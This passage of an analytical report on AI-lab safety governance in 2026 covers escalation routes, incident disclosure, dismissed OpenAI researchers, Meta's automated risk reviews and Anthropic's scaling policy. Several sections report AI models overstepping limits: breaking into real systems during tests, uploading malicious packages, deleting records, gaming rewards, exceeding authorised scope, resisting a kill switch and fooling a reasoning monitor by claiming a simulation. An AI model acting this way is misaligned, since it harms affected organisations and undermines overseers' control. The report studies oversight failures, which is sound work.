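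The dates are more precise for an incident involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. At least 44 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 10 more before it told the government. Late detection probably accounts for most of the delay. The rest is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI had information the government needed to check its own systems. A company that wants to establish the facts before alarming a foreign government can still send a short notice first and the details later.

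OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after outsiders had reported it publicly. On 16 September, the company released a set of six cases, the earliest from October 2025. In that case, a model that could not find a source to cite uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. OpenAI said the six cases were not a full account of the misconduct it knew about.

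On the same day, OpenAI opened a new route for such reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, whose senior leaders decide whether to investigate, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. They can classify a case as ready for disclosure, needing a minor investigation, or needing a larger one. Cases that are ready must be published within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays Axios's reporting. Larger cases can take longer, especially if they involve other organisations.

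The new route should help with escalation, because an employee no longer has to persuade her own manager that an odd result matters. The people who sort the reports also have the skill to tell serious reports from trivial ones. But they belong to the research organisation, and an embarrassing disclosure might interrupt its training runs. The deadlines are also weakest for the cases that most need them. The Medicare case involved another organisation, so it could have counted as a larger investigation, which has no fixed time limit. A publication deadline also can't replace a duty to warn the affected organisation, which may need to know within hours.

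### GPT-6.1 Astra: a warning that stopped a release

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October 2026. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved it because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This resembles the invented case of the agent and the folders, but here the finding reached people who were willing to give up the release date. In its November account, OpenAI says it held Astra back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

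On 7 August, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work on it until stricter security was in place. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was at that level, the first it had placed there. Pausing before it was sure was in line with its governance framework, which describes treating a threshold as crossed when OpenAI cannot rule this out. Such a rule protects testers, who rarely have proof and whose doubts would otherwise be easy to dismiss.

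The shelved release is further evidence that safety findings could still stop valuable work after the July reorganisation, but weaker evidence about the formal escalation path. Under the Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman or a person he designated had the authority to shelve the release. It is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommended doing so, or whether executives saw the results and acted on their own.

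The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI had halted training a week earlier after the incident of 20 September, and journalists and politicians were watching it closely. It also still had new models to sell after holding one back, since it went on to release others in the GPT-6.1 series. OpenAI might have been less willing to act on the same finding in a quiet month, if the model had been the only one it had ready.

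### Three safety researchers lose their jobs

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied whether humans can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, gives both sides' accounts.

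All three were worried about new model designs that would reason with less written text and so be harder to monitor. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose roughly two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

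This warning reached executives easily. Pachocki said publicly that he too feared a race towards models that nobody can monitor, and OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to commit to preventing it. Balesni seems to have achieved this through ordinary conversation, without a formal review by the SAG. Such informal access works well for an employee whom senior people know and trust, but he can lose it as soon as they stop trusting him.

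After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate. Korbak told colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for both research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR brought in Greenblatt to help, and Korbak talked to him through OpenAI's messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

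On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that the newest Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their messages to the person suspected of the leak to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later the company dismissed all three researchers in separate, simultaneous meetings.

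OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

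Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in an October letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that Korbak was the technical contact for METR while the company was still working out its rules for the investigation. Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked it to remove that access, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what it objected to.

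Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because the evidence consists of private messages, some of which are gone. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. Even Anthropic, which agreed to give METR access like that of an employee, told its staff not to share model architectures. An employer investigating a leak also has reason to worry about messages it can no longer check. But Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Two of the researchers also had jobs that required them to talk to outsiders, so the company needed to define clearly in advance what would break the rules.

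It is therefore doubtful that the former employees went outside the escalation path at all. They say they took their concerns to managers, executives and directors, and spoke to outside experts with permission. OpenAI says the breach was in how they handled information, whatever their reasons. Their letter went to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, so they were formally appealing to the bodies that oversee safety, but with no standing in the company.

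The dismissals may do the most harm among the staff who remain. Korbak said he was hearing from colleagues who were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations. His account is second-hand and he has a grievance, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure they aren't doing it too. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whoever is right about the dismissals. Staff can't yet easily avoid the problem by going to the outside assessors OpenAI admitted in November. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI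 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency, left after more than three years and criticised the company in an essay in The Atlantic. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarises the essay. He argues that OpenAI guarantees some failures by fixing problems only after they appear. His examples are the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear engineering and aviation, where redundancy is meant to keep one broken part or human mistake from causing a disaster.

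He criticises iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models step by step and learning from what goes wrong. A serious argument for the practice is that tests cannot reproduce everything users will do, so a limited release may reveal faults while the damage is still small. This argument is weaker for models that can act on their own, because a single fault may cause great damage before anyone learns from it. It also does not apply to failures during training and testing, where the attack on Hugging Face began.

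The order of events in 2026 mostly supports Robinson. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack on Hugging Face, and it promised disclosure criteria after Reuters reported on the wiki. The main exceptions are the decisions on the two Astra models, where the company acted on test results before a release had caused harm. OpenAI could also reply that it changed more than its paperwork when it halted training for 11 days.

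If Robinson is right about the culture, a better escalation path would not solve the problem on its own. A warning about something that has not yet happened could reach the chief executive and still seem less urgent than the next release. Robinson writes that he should have stayed and fought for a different way of thinking, but that the speed of work at the company made this nearly impossible.

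## Meta: risk review carried out by product teams

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has brought risk review closer to the product than OpenAI or Google, which moved their safety staff to new managers in 2026. In 2025, Meta began letting the teams that build a feature complete most of its risk review themselves, with software doing much of what specialists used to do. Meta's reviews mostly concern privacy, young users and harmful content rather than the dangerous capabilities of AI models, although the plan for this change also covered AI governance. Under a US government order, outsiders have a view of the privacy reviews but not the others.

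### From human reviewers to an instant decision

Until 2025, people carried out nearly all of Meta's privacy and "integrity" reviews, the latter covering problems such as violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Reviewers asked whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help toxic material spread, and a product team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) draws on internal documents to describe this system and the plan to replace most of the human review with AI.

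Under the plan, Meta would automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team verifies that it has met the requirements. Michel Protti, then chief privacy officer for product, told staff in March 2025 that the company was "empowering product teams". An employee told NPR that Meta had been expanding the process through April and May.

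The product team therefore both describes the project and judges whether it has met the requirements. Nobody outside the team has looked for problems, so there may be no safety finding at all, whereas in the hypothetical case of the failed test, a safety engineer had a finding that a manager could suppress.

A team can answer the questionnaire honestly and still miss a risk. Suppose a team adds a contact-suggestion tool to a messaging app. When asked whether it designed the tool for minors, the team answers no, because it designed the tool for everybody. The system returns the requirements for an adult product, the team meets them all, and the tool starts introducing 14-year-olds to strangers. A specialist in youth safety would probably have asked who uses the app.

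Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not mainly evaluate them on privacy. Their launch speed does count in their evaluations. Krieger added that some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-ticking that missed significant risks. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects that these assessments cover legal, ethical, privacy and security risks, and so need expertise from several disciplines.

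### Which reviews still went to specialists

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed that the process used a questionnaire and gave an instant decision, but said that people write the rules in advance, for example on how a new product must delete data, and the software applies them. A person takes over if the automated review flags an issue or if the rules do not cover an issue.

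The two accounts are partly compatible. Applying a written rule about deletion takes little judgement, but deciding that it is the only rule a project needs takes much more. The software can base that decision only on the information it has about the project, which comes largely from the product team.

NPR's and Sherman's accounts differ more on who sends a project to a specialist. According to the slide that NPR saw, projects could get a manual review if they involved new risks or their teams wanted more feedback. This review was no longer the default, and the product teams would decide whether to have one. Sherman described a system that automatically refers difficult cases to people. Both routes may exist. Neither NPR nor Sherman describes a right for specialists to review a project that has not been referred to them.

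Who defines "low-risk" also matters. The internal documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. This is consistent with Meta's statement, since most decisions in these areas may be low-risk, but wrongly classifying a decision as low-risk would do more harm there. Users in the European Union may have had more protection, because Meta's headquarters in Ireland kept control of product and data decisions for the EU.

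Meta's audits can show whether the system works, but they are a poor substitute for review before a launch. Suppose Meta carries out 30,000 reviews a year, automates 27,000 of them, and one automated decision in a hundred misses a serious risk. Auditors who read 300 automated decisions, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one and learning that the system has a fault. But they would find only about three of the year's roughly 270 bad decisions. Unless Meta then rechecked the remaining decisions, the other products would stay on the market with their faults.

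### Job cuts and the 2026 Risk Review

In October 2025 Meta dismissed more than 100 people from its risk organisation, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to a New York Times report cited in The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Protti told staff that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent and automated process had made the results more accurate and reliable. The cuts also affected programme managers for product risk, according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*.

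One argument for automation is that it frees specialists to spend longer on hard cases, but job cuts reduce that gain. If 200 specialists handled the 30,000 reviews, each would do 150 a year and spend about a day and a half on each one. If software took over 90% of the reviews, they would have three weeks for each remaining one. If Meta then halved the staff, those left would have a week and a half, still five times as long as before. The cuts alone therefore do not show that hard cases get less attention, though the extra time helps only if those cases reach a specialist.

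In March 2026, Protti described a broader version of the system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. Meta had turned its privacy review into a company-wide Risk Review that also covered safety and security. In most cases, AI first fills in forms and lists requirements. Experts check its accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact cases. Manual work is meant to be the fallback. Protti writes that the results are clear but gives no error rates or count of launches that the system delayed.

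Protti does not say how many of the first passes experts check. If they check every one, the instant decision is no longer final. The system has more clearly improved in what it reviews. It also scans product proposals and looks for gaps in code while engineers are writing it, so it no longer relies only on a team's answers to a questionnaire.

An older case shows why this could help. Facebook told parents that children using Messenger Kids, its app for under-13s, could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged in its 2023 *Order to Show Cause* that coding errors broke this promise. According to the order, from June 2018 to July 2019, when a child on an Android device started a group chat, the app did not check whether the other members were approved to talk to each other. The product team could have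 answered a questionnaire honestly but incorrectly, and a specialist who read only the plan would have missed the error too. Software that reads code might find such an error.

Meta cut nearly 8,000 jobs across the company in May 2026. People Matters' *Meta promises no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 after cutting 8,000 jobs* (2026) quotes an internal memo in favour of smaller teams with "more ownership". It is unclear whether any risk reviewers lost their jobs, but the reorganisation seems to give product teams still more responsibility.

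### The Federal Trade Commission's order

The FTC first placed Facebook under a privacy order in 2012. In 2019 the US government accused the company of violating it, and the settlement led to the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), which lasts at least 20 years. The order requires the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. If the risk is material, as with a product for minors or one that uses health data, the company must also write a report that includes any known safeguards it chose not to adopt and its reasons.

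The order does not require a person to carry out the review, or require the reviewer to be independent of the product team. Automating the review therefore does not obviously breach the order, provided that each review actually assesses the risks. The independence comes from people higher up in the company and people outside it.

An independent privacy committee of the board oversees the programme. Its members cannot be executives or employees, and they must be able to understand compliance programmes and privacy policies. Shareholders need two-thirds of the voting power to remove a member for privacy work done in good faith. The committee also approves the compliance officers who run the programme, and the company can remove them only if a majority of the committee agrees.

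One of these officers must be the chief privacy officer for product, the post Protti held when Meta automated its reviews. He could therefore refuse a product team without much fear of losing his job. The order gave no such protection to the reviewers whose jobs Meta cut in October 2025, so the protection applies only after a warning has reached the compliance officer.

The company chooses an outside assessor, but the committee and an FTC official must both approve the choice, and removing the assessor requires the agreement of a majority of the committee. The assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years and may not base a finding mainly on management's assurances. It may see all relevant information the company holds, except material for which the company can reasonably claim legal privilege, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. Each quarter, it also receives a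 list of every privacy decision and the reports on riskier products, at least 21 days before the committee meets.

The assessor reports to the committee every quarter, with management absent for part of each meeting. The company must also send each finished assessment to the FTC within ten days. The assessor must hand over its documents if the FTC asks for them, and cannot claim confidentiality or privilege. The evidence can therefore reach a regulator even if the board does not act on it. The company must also let the FTC interview any employee who agrees.

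Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and the compliance officers must certify every quarter and every year that the programme complies in all material respects. According to the FTC's fact sheet on the settlement, this exposes Zuckerberg personally to civil and criminal penalties, and he controls neither the committee nor the assessor. He therefore has good reason to want problems reported to him. But the order lets him rely on his own knowledge, certifications from knowledgeable staff and summaries of the quarter's reviews, so he can sign in good faith even if a product team and the software both miss a risk.

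The order is also limited to privacy and data security. It uses "integrity" to mean protecting data from corruption or destruction. If a product team misjudges whether a feature will spread violent content, the assessor may have no reason to investigate. The order does not give the assessor the power to stop a launch either.

The FTC proposed something close to that power in 2023. Under its proposal, Meta could not release a new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied fully and had no material gaps. The first assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, had examined the programme from October 2020 to April 2021. It found the main foundations in place, but also gaps and weaknesses that required substantial further work. The FTC used these findings to allege that Meta had failed to establish an effective programme. The public version of the document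 leaves out most of the details, so it is hard to judge how serious the gaps were. The Commission did not issue its decision about its authority to modify the order until January 2025, according to the case timeline in the FTC's *In the Matter of Facebook, Inc* (2025).

Protiviti found weaknesses in the old system, when people did nearly all the reviewing. Meta may be right that software applies known rules more consistently than people do.

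### What interviews with product managers and responsible-AI staff add

Researchers have heard criticism similar to Krieger's from staff at other companies. Two of the studies are old enough to treat as history. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI in industry. The most common problems were a lack of accountability, incentives that worked against responsible AI work, and companies that acted only under outside pressure. A workshop on the early findings led to recommendations for veto power at several levels of a company and better communication between levels.

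*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) reports interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so in the previous three years. These staff had no authority over products, relied on informal relationships, and clashed with product teams over features and release dates. The paper describes them as a low-ranking group trying to change large systems, and reports that rank affected whether they were heard and that they depended on support from leaders. They made the most progress when they could present a concern as a legal requirement or a product defect. At Meta, this would favour privacy concerns, which are backed by the FTC's order, over concerns about harmful content.

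The conflict over release dates probably also applies to companies that develop frontier models, where a delay can cost far more. The lack of authority applies less, because a test for biological or cyber risk can now trigger duties under a developer's safety framework. This gives testers a formal argument that most of these ethics staff lacked.

In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management roles in several countries. Some managers, mostly at larger companies, did little about responsible AI because they believed another team was handling it. One said of a tool he used, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". Another said that promotions depended on shipping products. In the survey, 77% said they or their teams were unclear about what responsible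 use meant, and 37% mentioned a lack of incentives. Only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

Earlier research found that engineers and ethics specialists saw product managers as the people they had to convince. But the managers Smith and colleagues interviewed thought their job was to uphold standards set by their leaders. This suggests that a concern can go unaddressed even when both people mean well, because the specialist waits for the manager to decide while the manager assumes the specialist's department has already approved the product.

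Respondents who reported support from leaders had about two to four times the odds of adopting each responsible practice, and those whose company had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is. If 3% of people without a policy did such tests, 14 times the odds would mean that about 30% of people with one did, or ten times as many. The survey also can't show that policies caused the testing, since companies that care about safety may adopt both.

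The study applies only partly to frontier developers. Fewer than half of the survey respondents described themselves as product managers, and the study accepted people who only used AI tools at work. Many interviewees were unsure about risks because they could not see inside models that other companies had built, whereas a manager at the company that trained a model can ask the people who trained it. But the wish for promotion and the temptation to leave a problem to another team do not depend on who built the model.

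Meta's process partly addresses this problem, because a product team that must verify its own compliance can't easily claim that it thought another department was responsible. In *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* (2020), Facebook had promised to make privacy "everyone's responsibility", which may leave nobody in particular to act. But teams could rely on the instant decision as they might have relied on another department. A manager who receives a list of requirements and meets them all may reasonably conclude that somebody has thought about every risk.

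### The case for leaving review with product teams

Specialists are scarce, and Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Protti writes that experts often spent hours collecting information and filling in forms before a review could start. If experts must approve every small change, they will probably skim the important ones too. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI because there is a limit to how much people can do. But she wanted people to keep checking the systems.

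Engineers who are responsible for a risk may also fix it sooner. Suppose an engineer learns from a scan that her new code keeps copies of deleted messages, and she fixes it that afternoon by changing a few lines. If a reviewer finds the same fault two days before the launch, six other features may already rely on the stored copies, and the repair could take weeks. Her manager then has much more reason to play down the fault than if it took an hour to fix. Early detection therefore reduces the conflict of interest that makes independent review necessary.

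This works best for risks that people understand well enough to write rules about, such as failing to delete data. It works less well for new problems, which are common with frontier models because a model can have abilities its developers did not plan. A former Meta employee told NPR that faster assessment seemed self-defeating, since people outside the company who scrutinized its launches regularly found problems it should have taken more seriously.

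The weakest part of the 2025 plan was that product teams could largely decide when to involve a specialist. Meta could change this without going back to reviewing everything manually. In the invented example, if specialists reviewed a random 5% of the automated projects before launch, they would do 1,350 more reviews a year. The 100 specialists left after the cuts would still have about a week for each review, compared with a day and a half under the old system. Product teams would also have more reason to fill in the questionnaire carefully, because they could not know which projects a specialist would read.

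## Anthropic: a responsible officer and a channel for reporting breaches

At Meta, product teams could largely decide whether a specialist looked at their work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes one employee responsible for carrying out its safety framework and gives staff a way to report breaches. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets out these rules and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

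### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure safety work has enough resources, proposes changes to the policy and interprets unclear wording. Reports of breaches go to the same person who interprets the policy and applies it to releases.

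Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in 2024, according to AI Productivity. He probably still held it in April 2026, when *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, listed the chief science officer among those who could veto a big advance in capabilities. The policy has no rule on who manages, appoints or removes the officer, whereas Meta needs the consent of a board committee to remove its privacy compliance officers. A chief science officer would normally report to the chief executive, who at Anthropic is Dario Amodei.

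Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing despite them. Its own experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive, Amodei, and the officer, Kaplan, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or deployment can go ahead. Both have to approve, so it seems that either can refuse. But Anthropic sets out no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and Amodei would have more power in one if he is Kaplan's manager.

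The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of the directors, normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. But the board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already about as dangerous. For example, if a new Claude model could help make a chemical weapon, and the main argument for going ahead was that two competitors already sold models that could do the same, the executives would need approval from the board and the Trust. This check is sensible because a company racing its rivals can nearly always point to a competitor. However, the executives have a good deal of control over how heavily the report relies on the argument.

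### What changed in February 2026

The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, made the commitment conditional on what competitors do.

The conditions apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or whose research could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk, it must delay until its own precautions are as good.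 It has no duty to delay in a close race against careless competitors, which is arguably the most dangerous situation.

Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and others continue, the careless ones set the pace. Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Mowshowitz replies that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, though he thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. In an April revision, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit.

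The rewrite added the Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals, so outsiders can see more of the company's reasoning. It also made breaches harder for staff to prove. Under the old policy, an employee could point to a missing safeguard and argue that the model had to wait. Now the executives judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so an employee who thinks they judged badly has no broken rule to report.

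### Following a concern through the channel

Suppose an engineer at Anthropic discovers that a filter against requests about biological weapons is not running for one group of users, although the latest Risk Report describes it as running for everyone. Anthropic promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy departures. If nobody has recorded this departure, she may have found a breach.

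Any member of staff can report a possible breach, by name or anonymously. The summary of an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* mentioned only the Responsible Scaling Officer as a recipient. Staff can now choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. They can send complaints about the officer's own conduct to a member of the board. The policy has no matching provision for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same decisions as the officer and may well manage the alternative recipient. Staff who are unsure whether they have found a breach can make an informal inquiry first, an option Anthropic introduced in February 2026.

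Anthropic must then investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document what it found. The policy sets no deadline in days and does not assign the investigation to a particular person or team. Anthropic promptly tells the board only if it concludes that the report is correct and the safety risk is material. Otherwise the report appears in a quarterly update, so directors may not learn of it for nearly three months, by which time the model could be on sale. The updates include reports that management rejected, so a director could ask why if management had rejected nine out of ten.

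The Trust does not receive these reports at any stage. It gets regular briefings on the Risk Reports, and a director could tell it about a complaint.

Anthropic promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises might not have settled the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, because OpenAI said it objected to how they had handled information.

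The channel also covers only breaches of the policy. After the policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late and left basic techniques out of others. Staff can easily report shortcomings like these, but the failed test of the invented agent would probably not qualify, because the policy covers only catastrophic risks.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

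The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot itself dismiss Amodei, and that its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, directors chosen by the Trust have held a majority since 14 April 2026. Later that month, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

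These powers work slowly. If trustees learned two days before a release that a test had failed, they could call the directors they elected. They could stop the release themselves only if it depended on a Risk Report that needed their approval. Replacing directors would take longer than two days and might seem drastic over one disputed result.

Competence is another concern. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve when it issued its 2011 guidance on effective challenge. He knows how supervisors question a bank, but he would need others to explain an evaluation of an AI model. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. In *Anthropic Files Its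 S-1*, Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and argues that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### Reviewers who disagreed with Anthropic

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff with ordinary clearance get a version with minimal cuts. Until July 2026, all staff with ordinary clearance were supposed to get the full text. Anthropic changed this because some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Some employees also write formal criticism. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed an earlier report on sabotage by AI models, and METR received a draft of that review (METR, 2025).

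Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their comments may arrive after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

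METR disagreed with Anthropic in early 2026 over a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version from Anthropic dated 3 March, in which it still found several places where the reasoning was too weak. Its main disagreement was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, meaning how likely Anthropic's tests were to detect a model with dangerous tendencies. METR expected Anthropic to publish a text much like the revised one, so although the document changed during the review, the two sides did not reach agreement.

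The process was similar for the February Risk Report's section on automated research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that METR saw five passages withheld from the public, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to amend the public text.

METR could assess only the evidence that Anthropic had found. In January 2026, before either document existed, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computer systems during a test. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

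### The incidents disclosed from July 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. All three happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data and deleted records.

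The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It found the January incident about seven months after it happened, and only while collecting transcripts for METR's investigation. Its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed those transcripts. A later search of 481 million found no further cases as serious.

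Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alarm within minutes could have cut most of them short. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. As with OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, the failure was in detection, and the reporting channel could not help until an employee knew there was something to report.

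Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly halted its own, and stopped some riskier training for several weeks. The company writes "We paused" without saying who gave the order, which could have been Kaplan, Amodei or the head of a security team. The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer approval over development and deployment, but it is unclear whether a test run by an outside partner counts as either. This matters because an evaluator who wants to stop a test in the next emergency needs to know whom to call.

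The company evidently does stop work when it recognises a problem. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. But it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training for longer. So the first person to read a warning can dismiss it, even if an officer higher up would have acted on it.

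Anthropic's changes after the incidents were technical and did not alter the officer's duties or the reporting channel. It introduced a monitor that blocks an attempted escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside partners to verify before each test that internet access is closed, to state which systems a model may attack, and to monitor runs live. It also agreed to an investigation by METR. When Anthropic checked its new monitors against the old transcripts, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

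Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since Claude apparently believed its targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the milder claim also appeared in a letter to Congress and that Anthropic later walked it back. Anthropic attributes the error to its wish to disclose quickly. That is plausible, but the first explanation also suited the company better, which is a reason to have someone independent check such statements before they go out.

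The August Risk Report disclosed another problem late, and Anthropic may also have discovered it late. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the Risk Reports but changed his mind because the company revealed alarming facts that it could have kept to itself. The reports appear to be more useful for getting Anthropic to admit problems than for finding them early.

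### Moving 150 product engineers to security

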